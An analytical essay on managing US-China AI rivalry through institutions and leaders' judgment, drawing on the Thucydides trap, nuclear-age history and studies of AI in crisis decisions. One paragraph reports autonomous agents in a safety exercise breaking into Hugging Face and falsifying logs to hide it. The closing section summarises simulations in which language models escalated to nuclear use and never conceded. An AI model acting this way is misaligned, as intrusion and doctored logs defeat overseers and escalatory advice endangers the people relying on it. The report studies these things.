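# Can international institutions and political wisdom manage great-power rivalry over AI?

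## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Great-power rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI) is the competition among the strongest states, above all the United States and China, to lead in a technology with military, economic and scientific uses. American companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and run them on the most advanced chips. Chinese companies compete mainly by openly releasing cheaper models. Many statesmen, scientists and scholars argue that when a technology gives states new power over one another, states must develop shared rules, mutual understanding and stable institutions to match. Whether that argument holds for AI is a practical question at the end of 2026, because the American and Chinese governments are trying both to get ahead of each other and to contain AI's dangers together.

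President Donald Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Beijing accuses Washington of wanting to monopolize the industry. In May, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who wants the two countries to develop and govern the technology jointly. After a summit in Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents to each other, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The talks are officially called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the White House has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general since September. In its older, narrower sense, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human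 ability in nearly all intellectual work.

### The terms

A great power is a state strong enough to threaten any other state's security and to shape the rules others live by, as Britain was in the nineteenth century, when it controlled the seas. Strategic rivalry is lasting competition between states that each see the other's gains in power as a possible threat. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a set of historical summaries from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a clear case between France and the Hapsburgs. Francis I of France wanted to be Holy Roman emperor mainly to keep the title from Charles of Spain. When Charles won the election in 1519, Francis predicted war between them. They and their heirs fought on and off for forty years.

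No government stands above states to settle their disputes. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning that states have no common enforcer, though there can still be a good deal of order among them. In the 1490s, Pope Alexander VI was the closest thing to a higher authority over Spain and Portugal, both Catholic kingdoms. He drew a line through the Atlantic to divide new discoveries between them, but Portugal rejected it, and the two crowns had to negotiate a different line.

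Where nobody enforces the peace, states arm to protect themselves. This produces the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safe make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. In the 1620s the Hapsburg general Albrecht von Wallenstein planned a Baltic fleet because he feared Swedish intervention in Germany. He saw the plan as purely defensive, but the Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, took it as proof that the Hapsburgs meant to contain him, and in 1630 he invaded. The security dilemma becomes an arms race when each side builds weapons because the other does, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War.

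An international institution is a lasting set of rules and practices that states accept for their dealings with one another. It may or may not have an organisation, meaning a body with staff, to run it. The Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal agreed in 1494, had no secretariat, yet the line it drew defined their spheres well into the eighteenth century. The Concert of Europe also had little formal organisation. *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) points out that five mostly undemocratic powers used it to settle their disputes peacefully for most of the nineteenth century. An organisation can also come before shared rules. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, but its existence doesn't establish whether those members will come to follow common rules.

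Arms control is restraint that possible enemies agree to in building, testing, placing or using military capabilities. For example, in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The planned incident channel is a confidence-building measure because it would not require either side to give up chips or models.

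Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors each watched the other side destroy its missiles. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks comparable verification is impossible for AI. He told Fox News in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

Managing a rivalry is also different from ending it. Spain and Portugal kept competing within limits after 1494, whereas England and the Dutch Republic ended their rivalry by joining forces in 1688, after several naval wars. Proposals for AI usually aim to manage the rivalry. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a comment for the state magazine *Beijing Review*, 梁 (2026) asks whether the leading technological powers can compete and cooperate without sliding into domination or permanent confrontation. In May, Xi used the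 phrase "constructive strategic stability" for the relationship he and Trump had agreed on, and analysts read it in much the same way, as long-term competition kept within limits. Nobody in either government is proposing to end the competition, and it would be unfair to judge the argument for institutions by whether they end it.

### Four premises

The claim that institutions and political wisdom can manage the rivalry over AI rests on four premises.

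1. AI changes what rivals can do to one another faster than existing arrangements adapt.
2. Unmanaged rivalry leads to results worse for all than restraint would.
3. Shared rules, mutual understanding and stable institutions can change what rivals do.
4. Leaders have the judgment and the time to build them.

The full claim requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the full claim only about a 41 percent chance. In practice each premise can be partly true, and a modest hotline could be worth having even if more ambitious schemes fail. But people who reject the claim usually reject one premise in particular, and it helps to know which one.

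The incidents of 2026 count against the view that AI will spread slowly enough, through ordinary firms and armies, for existing arrangements to keep up. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI systems, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Washington and Beijing have not finished the preparations needed to warn each other of such an event. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each first needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report it, and that the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be to warrant a warning.

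Those who want to win the race dispute the second premise. "Worse for all" means that even the winner would have done better under restraint. That is clearly true if the race ends in a nuclear exchange or in a system that nobody controls, but much less clear if one side ends up comfortably ahead without a war. Sacks's warning against handing "the whole ball game to China" makes sense only if one side can win. Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about how likely each of these outcomes is.

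Doubts about the third premise are older than AI. If states obey rules only when the rules suit them, an agreement only commits them to what they would have done anyway. The fourth premise can fail even if the other three hold, because a workable arrangement may come too late or find no leader willing to make the sacrifices it requires. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve at present, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the summit that a formal agreement might be near impossible, but that the two leaders needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

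### The Thucydides trap

The best-known evidence that unmanaged rivalry ends badly comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. The Athenian historian Thucydides attributed the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison argues that when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, the strain between them makes war likely, and even routine events can start it. He calls this pattern the Thucydides trap. His project at the Belfer Center found sixteen such cases since 1500, twelve of which ended in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France facing Germany since the 1990s.

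CNA's *Xi’s ‘Thucydides’ Trap’ warning during summit with Trump revives debate* reports that Xi asked Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could overcome the Thucydides Trap. In Washington that September, Xi declared that it "can be overcome". Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, thought this might be the most consequential line of the visit.

How much we can conclude from the sixteen cases depends on how Allison's team chose them. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team searched standard histories for every contest between a rising and a ruling power, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements among historians. The team studied rapid shifts in the balance of power as a cause of war, which it defined as a conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. It argues that the usual concerns about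 selection bias do not apply because it tried to collect every case rather than a sample. It also concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power.

That concession undermines much of the defence, because nobody can collect every case without a rule for what counts as one. Graduate students and faculty at New York University who replicated the project found that it never formally defines "rising" or "ruling" power and relies heavily on that one reference history. Hanania asks why the project counts Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s, where the states involved were all allies, but not America's replacement of France in Indochina. The project's website listed fourteen further candidates, only seven of which ended in war. Adding them gives 19 wars in 30 cases.

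The drop from 75 to 63 percent matters more than its size suggests. If war and peace were equally likely in every contest, chance alone would produce twelve or more wars in sixteen about 4 percent of the time, which is below the customary 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. It would produce nineteen or more in thirty about 10 percent of the time, which is above the threshold. Both calculations overstate the evidence because they treat the cases as independent. Allison counts the German and Japanese challenges of the mid-twentieth century as two wars, although both belong to the Second World War.

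Hanania makes the more damaging complaint that Allison picks only pairs in which one state already threatens to displace the other. He compares this to finding the most aggressive men in a bar, counting how often they end up fighting, and drawing conclusions about any two strong men. A country can grow rich without challenging anyone militarily, as Japan did after 1945, and Allison's list leaves such countries out. If Hanania is right, what looks inevitable is partly the result of policy, and leaders have more room to avoid war than Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases implies.

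The strategist Lawrence Freedman (2017), in *Destined for War*, a review that takes its title from Allison's book, doubts that rivalries between early modern monarchies hold any lesson for states with nuclear weapons. Hanania counts one war in seven cases since the middle of the twentieth century, including the extra candidates. Freedman also thinks Allison misreads 1914. The naval race between Britain and Germany was over before July of that year, and the war grew from a dispute between Austria and Serbia that Germany and Russia mishandled. On this account, bad judgment in handling allies and the crisis did much to cause the war that is Allison's central modern example.

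The file also consists mostly of European cases. Ma and Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions*, studied 1,500 years of East Asian history and found that almost every change of regime before the twentieth century began with internal challenges. They argue that the region stayed stable for long periods despite huge differences in power because its states agreed on each state's rank and renewed that understanding through ritual, such as Korea's regular tribute missions to the Ming and Qing courts. This is evidence that shared rules can change what rivals do. It applies poorly to the present, though, because the understanding depended on an accepted hierarchy, and neither Washington nor Beijing accepts second place.

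None of this shows that shifts in power are harmless. Lynch and Hoffman (2020) surveyed many of the recent major studies of great-power transitions since 1500 and found that the vast majority of transitions involved a direct clash, although the studies draw on the same few centuries, so their findings are hardly independent. In an *H-Diplo* discussion of the political scientist Steve Chan's book-length critique of Allison (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), the reviewer Jack Levy agrees with Chan that a power transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. But Levy adds that such a factor can still raise the probability of war a great deal. He argues that the rising state may attack to take what it thinks its new strength entitles it to, or the declining state may attack early, while it can still win.

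Levy also points out that Allison's count leaves out whether the rising state was dissatisfied with the existing order. In the older theory of power transitions, which A.F.K. Organski set out in 1958, a rising state fights only if it is dissatisfied. The United States overtook Britain without a war, plausibly because it liked the order Britain had built and wanted only a larger share. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure dissatisfaction, so the theory remains hard to test. But rules and bargaining can affect how dissatisfied a state is, though they have little effect on relative growth rates.

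Allison says he is not proposing "iron laws", though he has also written that war between the United States and China is more likely than not "judging by the historical record". The first statement is more defensible, because twelve wars in sixteen cases are not a basis for forecasting what these two countries will do. The cases do support a weaker version of the second premise, which is that a fast change in relative power, together with fear on one or both sides, is dangerous enough to be worth managing.

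### What would count as success

Success would mean that the great powers do not go to war with one another, that AI causes no catastrophic accident, and that restraint outlasts the leaders who agreed to it.

War here means direct fighting that meets the project's threshold of 1,000 deaths a year. This threshold is stricter than it may seem. Even the Cold War includes a failure if China is counted as a great power in 1950, when Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea.

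A catastrophic accident is an unintended event that kills on the scale of a war or takes systems that whole societies depend on out of human control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital by mistake. That would be grave and would justify using the incident channel, but it would not be catastrophic by this definition. A fault that reached the command of nuclear weapons would meet the definition.

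The requirement that restraint last distinguishes institutions from friendships between leaders. Two leaders who get on may hold back for a few years, but their successors may not. The Treaty of Tordesillas easily passed this test because both kingdoms remembered a costly and indecisive war, and both crowns feared excommunication more than a bad bargain. The treaty also served the signatories' shared interest in keeping everyone else out of the New World, so an arrangement can pass the test and still be bad for those who had no part in it.

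Peace alone would not prove the claim, because deterrence or luck could also produce it. Evidence for it would be a government that gives up something it wanted and could have had in order to follow a rule, and keeps doing so after the people who made the rule have left office.

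## Political wisdom: what it means and whether it has prevented disaster

The case for institutions assumes leaders have the judgment and time to build them. Scientists and philosophers have doubted this for at least a century. They agreed that technical power was growing faster than judgment, but they asked leaders for very different things.

### Power and judgment from 1924 to 2023

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) in reply to the biologist J.B.S. Haldane, who expected science to make people happier. Russell argued that an animal species in a stable environment reaches a balance between its instincts and its circumstances, which a sudden change upsets. Dogs, for example, overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce appetite to survive. Russell thought people have a similar appetite for rivalry, and that science lets whole nations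 indulge it. In his view, technical knowledge does not correct this, because it helps rulers reach their aims without making the aims more sensible.

Russell asked little of leaders because he expected little of them. His only solid hope was that one group, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and that its rule would gradually develop into a world government. He expected that government to be cruel at first, and he wondered whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable. His remedy in 1924 was therefore closer to winning the race than to arms control. Believing that power has grown faster than judgment does not necessarily lead someone to favour agreements between rivals.

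The Danish physicist Niels Bohr drew the opposite conclusion. He learned of the American and British atomic project in 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark. In a July 1944 memorandum to President Franklin Roosevelt, he wrote that a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. Bohr published this memorandum and two later ones in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He wanted Washington and London to discuss controlling atomic weapons with their wartime allies, chiefly the Soviet Union, before the bomb was ready. They could begin by asking what each ally would do if physics made such a weapon possible. In March 1945 he warned that if they waited until competition was well under way, the offer would look like coercion, which no great nation would accept.

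Roosevelt had encouraged Bohr in August 1944, but in September he and Winston Churchill decided to keep the bomb secret. In 1948 Bohr tried again, proposing that the United States offer the Soviet Union mutual openness. He published his public letter in 1950, when the Soviet Union already had a bomb. It is hard to know whether an earlier offer would have worked. Soviet spies were inside the project, so secrecy protected less than Roosevelt and Churchill supposed, but Stalin would also have learned little from an offer.

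*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) made a related case from inside the bomb project. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory asked the US government not to attack Japan without warning and to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. They feared that other countries would never trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee advising the government had already recommended on 1 June, ten days before the scientists finished, that the bomb be used without warning.

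Franck and colleagues proposed that international agents ration uranium ore or account for every pound mined, because they thought no country could stake its existence on another's signature. If the American government thought international control unlikely, they advised it to delay even a demonstration of the bomb, so that rivals would start late and the American lead would grow. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

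By 1955 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and Russell was proposing a different remedy. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) and nine other scientists asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. They thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would collapse as soon as war broke out, because a side that built the bombs would defeat one that did not. They still welcomed a ban as a first step, because it would ease the fear of surprise attack. Thirty years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly made a similar admission about nuclear war, though not about war in general.

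Hans Morgenthau, the most influential American realist of the period, expected states to go on pursuing power. In *A Realist Theory of International Politics*, he asked their leaders for prudence, by which he meant weighing the consequences of each possible action. In an extract in *The Nine Rules of Diplomacy* (IR Folks from Times Past, 2011), he tells diplomats to consider politics from other nations' point of view and to compromise on everything that is not vital. He also thought nuclear weapons had changed what security requires. A state could once make itself safer while making others less safe, but now it could protect itself from nuclear destruction only by making the others safe too.

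In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, applied the worry to AI. He wrote that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas, which printing then spread, whereas AI is a powerful technology that still lacks a philosophy to guide it. He thought online politics was making the problem worse by leaving leaders no time to reflect. Yet he asked only for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national vision, and proposed no joint action by rival powers.

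Five years later, Kissinger went further in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with Graham Allison, who had popularised the Thucydides trap. Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet privately and explain to each other how they judged AI's dangers and what they were doing about them. They proposed that American and Chinese scientists then advise both leaders, and that governments eventually set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons as the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks.

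Kissinger and Allison argued that no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival, and they did not ask for a pause. They also thought the nuclear record might be a poor guide because companies rather than governments lead AI development, inspectors cannot count AI systems as they count missiles, and the technology moves too fast for negotiations that take decades. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, an article in The Strategist, raises the political difficulty that Washington would be asking Beijing to help keep dangerous AI from spreading while using export controls to keep advanced technology from China.

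### What political wisdom means

Political wisdom is leaders' practical judgment about goals and limits, including their ability to see how a rival interprets what they do. It resembles the virtue Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which an essay in E-International Relations finds in Morgenthau's account of diplomacy.

Political wisdom differs from intelligence, which helps people find the means to an end they may have chosen badly. Very able officials ran the American war in Indochina, yet Morgenthau considered it the outstanding example in his time of leaders refusing to abandon an untenable position.

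Goodwill is not enough either. Morgenthau believed that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler, had better motives than Churchill, who cared more about personal and national power. Yet Chamberlain's policy helped bring on the Second World War. Russell, by contrast, wrote in 1924 that only kindliness could save the world. Morgenthau's view is more convincing for rival states, because a government can rarely be sure of another's motives, and a well-meaning one can still misjudge what its rival wants.

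Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, divide the problem facing leaders into interpretation and response. Leaders must first decide whether a rival is arming out of fear or ambition, and then whether to reassure or deter it. A leader who is wrongly suspicious can create hostility that neither side wanted, while misplaced trust leaves the country open to coercion. Since nobody can fully know what another government is thinking, a wise leader may trust a rival very little and still take care not to frighten it.

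Observers can look for four signs of this judgment before they know the outcome. One is that a leader can state the rival's fear in terms the rival accepts. Booth and Wheeler give the example of American missile defences, which the George W. Bush administration justified as protection against Iran and North Korea. Critics in Russia and China feared that the United States might one day destroy most of their countries' missiles in a first strike and use the defences to stop the rest. An American official who could explain that fear in terms a Russian planner recognised would show this sign, even if the official still favoured the defences.

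AI policy offers a current example. In October 2026 a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Washington treats any narrowing of its technological lead as a threat in itself. He feared that Americans could use the language of arms control to lock in their advantage. He thus stated clearly one Chinese fear that American officials can address. But he also attributed American policy to "hegemonic anxiety", a description of their worries that few officials in Washington would accept.

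Another sign of political wisdom is that a leader gives something up now to avoid a shared loss later. Bohr asked for this when he wanted the side that was ahead to make the first offer. A third sign is that the leader leaves the rival a way to back down without humiliation. Morgenthau's rule was that a state should never put itself in a position from which it cannot retreat without losing face, and a leader who wants a settlement has reason to keep the rival out of such a position too. The last sign is that the leader binds successors through a treaty or law that would be hard to undo.

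These signs do not guarantee a good result. At Munich in 1938, Chamberlain accepted a German grievance, made concessions to avoid war and gave Hitler an easy way to back down. He failed because Hitler wanted conquest more than he feared anyone. A leader who looks for fear behind a rival's actions must also consider that the rival may be acting from ambition, and keep enough strength to resist that ambition. Morgenthau's rules likewise require a state to back its vital interests with adequate power.

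### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers, and at first Kennedy himself, leaned towards an air strike. He knew that a wider war could be ruinous. According to Kissinger and Allison, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

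Six days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy's conduct shows three of the signs fairly clearly. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told him that Khrushchev needed to be able to claim he had saved Cuba from invasion, and the settlement let him do so. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to retreat before anyone had bombed his troops. Kennedy also made a real concession by agreeing to remove the missiles in Turkey, which were part of an ally's defences. Khrushchev suffered more because he retreated in public, and the colleagues who removed him two years later held it against him.

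Kennedy and Khrushchev also followed Morgenthau's advice never to let a weak ally make the decisions. His classic example is the Crimean War, in which Turkey provoked Russia in 1853 and drew Britain and France into a war over a dispute they had nearly settled. In 1962 Khrushchev settled with Kennedy without consulting Fidel Castro, who had urged him to consider a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Kennedy did not tell the Turkish government about the private part of the deal.

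The settlement did much less to bind successors. The two governments set up a hotline and agreed a partial test ban the following year, but they kept the bargain over Turkey secret. For years most Americans believed that Khrushchev had simply given way to firmness, which was a poor lesson for later leaders to take into a crisis. The two leaders' restraint in October also does not excuse their earlier actions. Khrushchev had deployed the missiles in secret, and Kennedy had backed a failed invasion of Cuba the year before.

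Some of what went right in the Cuban missile crisis had little to do with Kennedy or Khrushchev. Kennedy did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invading army. On 27 October Soviet officers there shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate at once. The same day, another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace.

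Also on that day, American ships dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Nautilus recounts that two of the three senior officers on board thought a full attack had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at a nearby American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The story relies heavily on crew members' recollections from decades later, which differ on how close the submarine came to firing. If it is broadly right, Arkhipov showed good judgment, but it was chance that he was aboard B-59 and not one of the other three submarines in the group.

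Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed its peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck". Acheson had argued for an air strike, so he had some reason to credit luck rather than Kennedy, who rejected his advice. Still, Kennedy's choices cannot explain what happened on a Soviet submarine that he did not know carried a nuclear torpedo.

### The two scares of 1983

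National leaders had even less to do with the false alarm of 26 September 1983. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

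Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. His reasoning was mostly technical. The case shows the value of a person who can question a machine, but it is weak evidence about whether heads of government see their rivals clearly.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. He did not know how seriously some people in Moscow took the possibility of a surprise attack, and he might have given different advice if he had. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders really feared that the exercise was cover for a strike.

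Reagan later wrote that he was surprised that many Soviet officials genuinely feared an American attack. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. This is evidence that a leader can learn to recognize a rival's fear, but Reagan did so after the danger had passed.

Chatham House (2022) finds that human judgment has often kept near misses from becoming disasters, though it acknowledges considerable debate about which cases were really close. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that governments keep many relevant files classified, so the true number of close calls is presumably higher than the number publicly known.

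### Luck, hindsight and unreliable leaders

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people are too confident that leaders can control nuclear crises, and that this overconfidence is dangerous. He doubts that nuclear weapons automatically make leaders afraid and therefore careful. His main case is France. He used new archival material to trace how people there interpreted the Cuban missile crisis, and found some of the sources of overconfidence in an especially acute form.

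Survival alone is weak evidence that good judgment prevented nuclear war. Suppose that good judgment kept the chance of war at 5 percent in each of the three episodes of 1962 and 1983, or that the chance was 30 percent each time and the world was lucky. The probability of surviving all three is about 86 percent in the first case and 34 percent in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two accounts equally likely should now put about 71 percent on the first. This rough calculation treats the episodes as independent and ignores any that remain secret.

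Luck and judgment may both have mattered. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, list accidents and failures of self-control as separate sources of danger when states deliberately run risks to make each other give way. A leader's self-control cannot prevent every accident, but it can reduce the number of situations in which one could start a war. Invading Cuba in 1962 would have left many more officers, frightened and under fire, in charge of nuclear weapons. The blockade was safer, though it led American crews to drop depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59.

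Morgenthau's own chapter gives some support to the suspicion that wisdom is only a name for success. He quotes Abraham Lincoln's remark that if things ended badly, "ten angels swearing I was right would make no difference". Yet Morgenthau also proposes to judge statesmen by the foreseeable consequences of their acts, and others can examine their foresight before the outcome is known. By that standard, Kennedy deserves credit for avoiding an invasion that he could see might escalate, but not for avoiding Soviet battlefield weapons he knew nothing about. The four signs help to make this distinction, although anyone who already knows about the 1962 crisis will tend to pick signs that Kennedy showed. They would be more convincing if observers applied them to a crisis whose outcome was still unknown.

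Others accept that wise leaders matter but argue that nobody should depend on them. Morgenthau cites George Washington's view that few people can keep sacrificing their own interest to the common good, and that no institution that assumes otherwise can succeed. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* describes many of the newer nuclear powers as personalistic regimes, in which one ruler's biases can shape policy with little check from institutions or public opinion. These biases include overconfidence and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and how much it will cost.

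This is a good reason to build safeguards that work under mediocre leaders. Kissinger and Allison mention one from the Cold War, an electronic lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. Such a lock on B-59's torpedo would have made Arkhipov's veto less important.

Yet someone has to build the safeguards. Russell saw the difficulty in 1924, when he imagined a drug that would make rulers kind and concluded that only people who were already kind would administer it. Institutions partly avoid this problem because they do not require every leader to be wise all the time. A few leaders can use a favourable moment to set up something that their successors find hard to abandon. But leaders can also miss that moment. Washington did not propose international control of atomic energy until 1946, after Hiroshima, and Moscow rejected it, much as Bohr had feared.

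Leaders also need judgment to use institutions well. In 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland, clearly violating the Covenant of the League of Nations, the interwar body for keeping the peace. Britain and France, already at war with Germany, led the League in expelling the Soviet Union and prepared to send troops to Finland. They were right about the law but had not considered what enforcing it would do to them. By Morgenthau's account, they avoided war with Germany and the Soviet Union at the same time only because Sweden refused to let the troops cross its territory.

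Judgment of this kind takes time, so Kissinger's complaint about leaders who have no chance to reflect matters as much as his worry about machines. Kennedy had six days before he had to speak publicly, and if he had acted on the advice he received on the first day, he would probably have bombed Cuba.

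## What AI changes in the rivalry between great powers

AI could leave leaders with much less time to think than Kennedy had during the Cuban missile crisis. Armed forces are adopting it to sort incoming information and suggest responses, and a leader who expects the other side to act within minutes may not dare to deliberate for six days, as Kennedy did. AI might also help a state find a rival's hidden nuclear weapons, attack its computers more often, or build a lead that the rival fears will last. A state that hurries to get ahead could lose control of its own AI systems. The evidence for these dangers is uneven, and some of AI's effects could make war less likely.

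### Less time in a crisis

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US Defense Department strategy for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The strategy uses AI to interpret incoming information fast enough for commanders to act on it. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same network.

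This does not give a machine the power to launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a president with minutes to decide must rely almost entirely on the assessment provided, and software may have written it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises the concern that leaders will trust such assessments too much and that an adversary could manipulate the AI behind them. It also questions whether every nuclear power would keep humans in charge. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and a weak state that is losing ground might want something similar.

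AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Software that compared many sensors at once might have settled Petrov's doubts about the 1983 false alarm sooner. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests using AI before a crisis to explore where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it. But if rival governments fear each other's speed, they will be tempted to use the time they save to act sooner.

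### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out what advice AI would give by putting large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in imaginary crises. Fujimoto and Benz describe a study in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now several generations old.

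*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

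In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 to it twice. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne calls the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

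The result most relevant to speed is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all its open-ended games and won 75 percent of those with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

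The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with enough territory won. Conceding could therefore hardly ever help a side win, and civilian deaths had no effect on who won. A model that played well would look reckless to anyone who treated the war as real.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22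 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Part of the difference between these figures and Payne's 95 percent is arithmetic. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in nearly half the games. An adviser that rarely gives reckless advice can therefore still be dangerous if leaders consult it often enough. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules and the pressures of a long crisis.

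Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. The five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have been more consistent.

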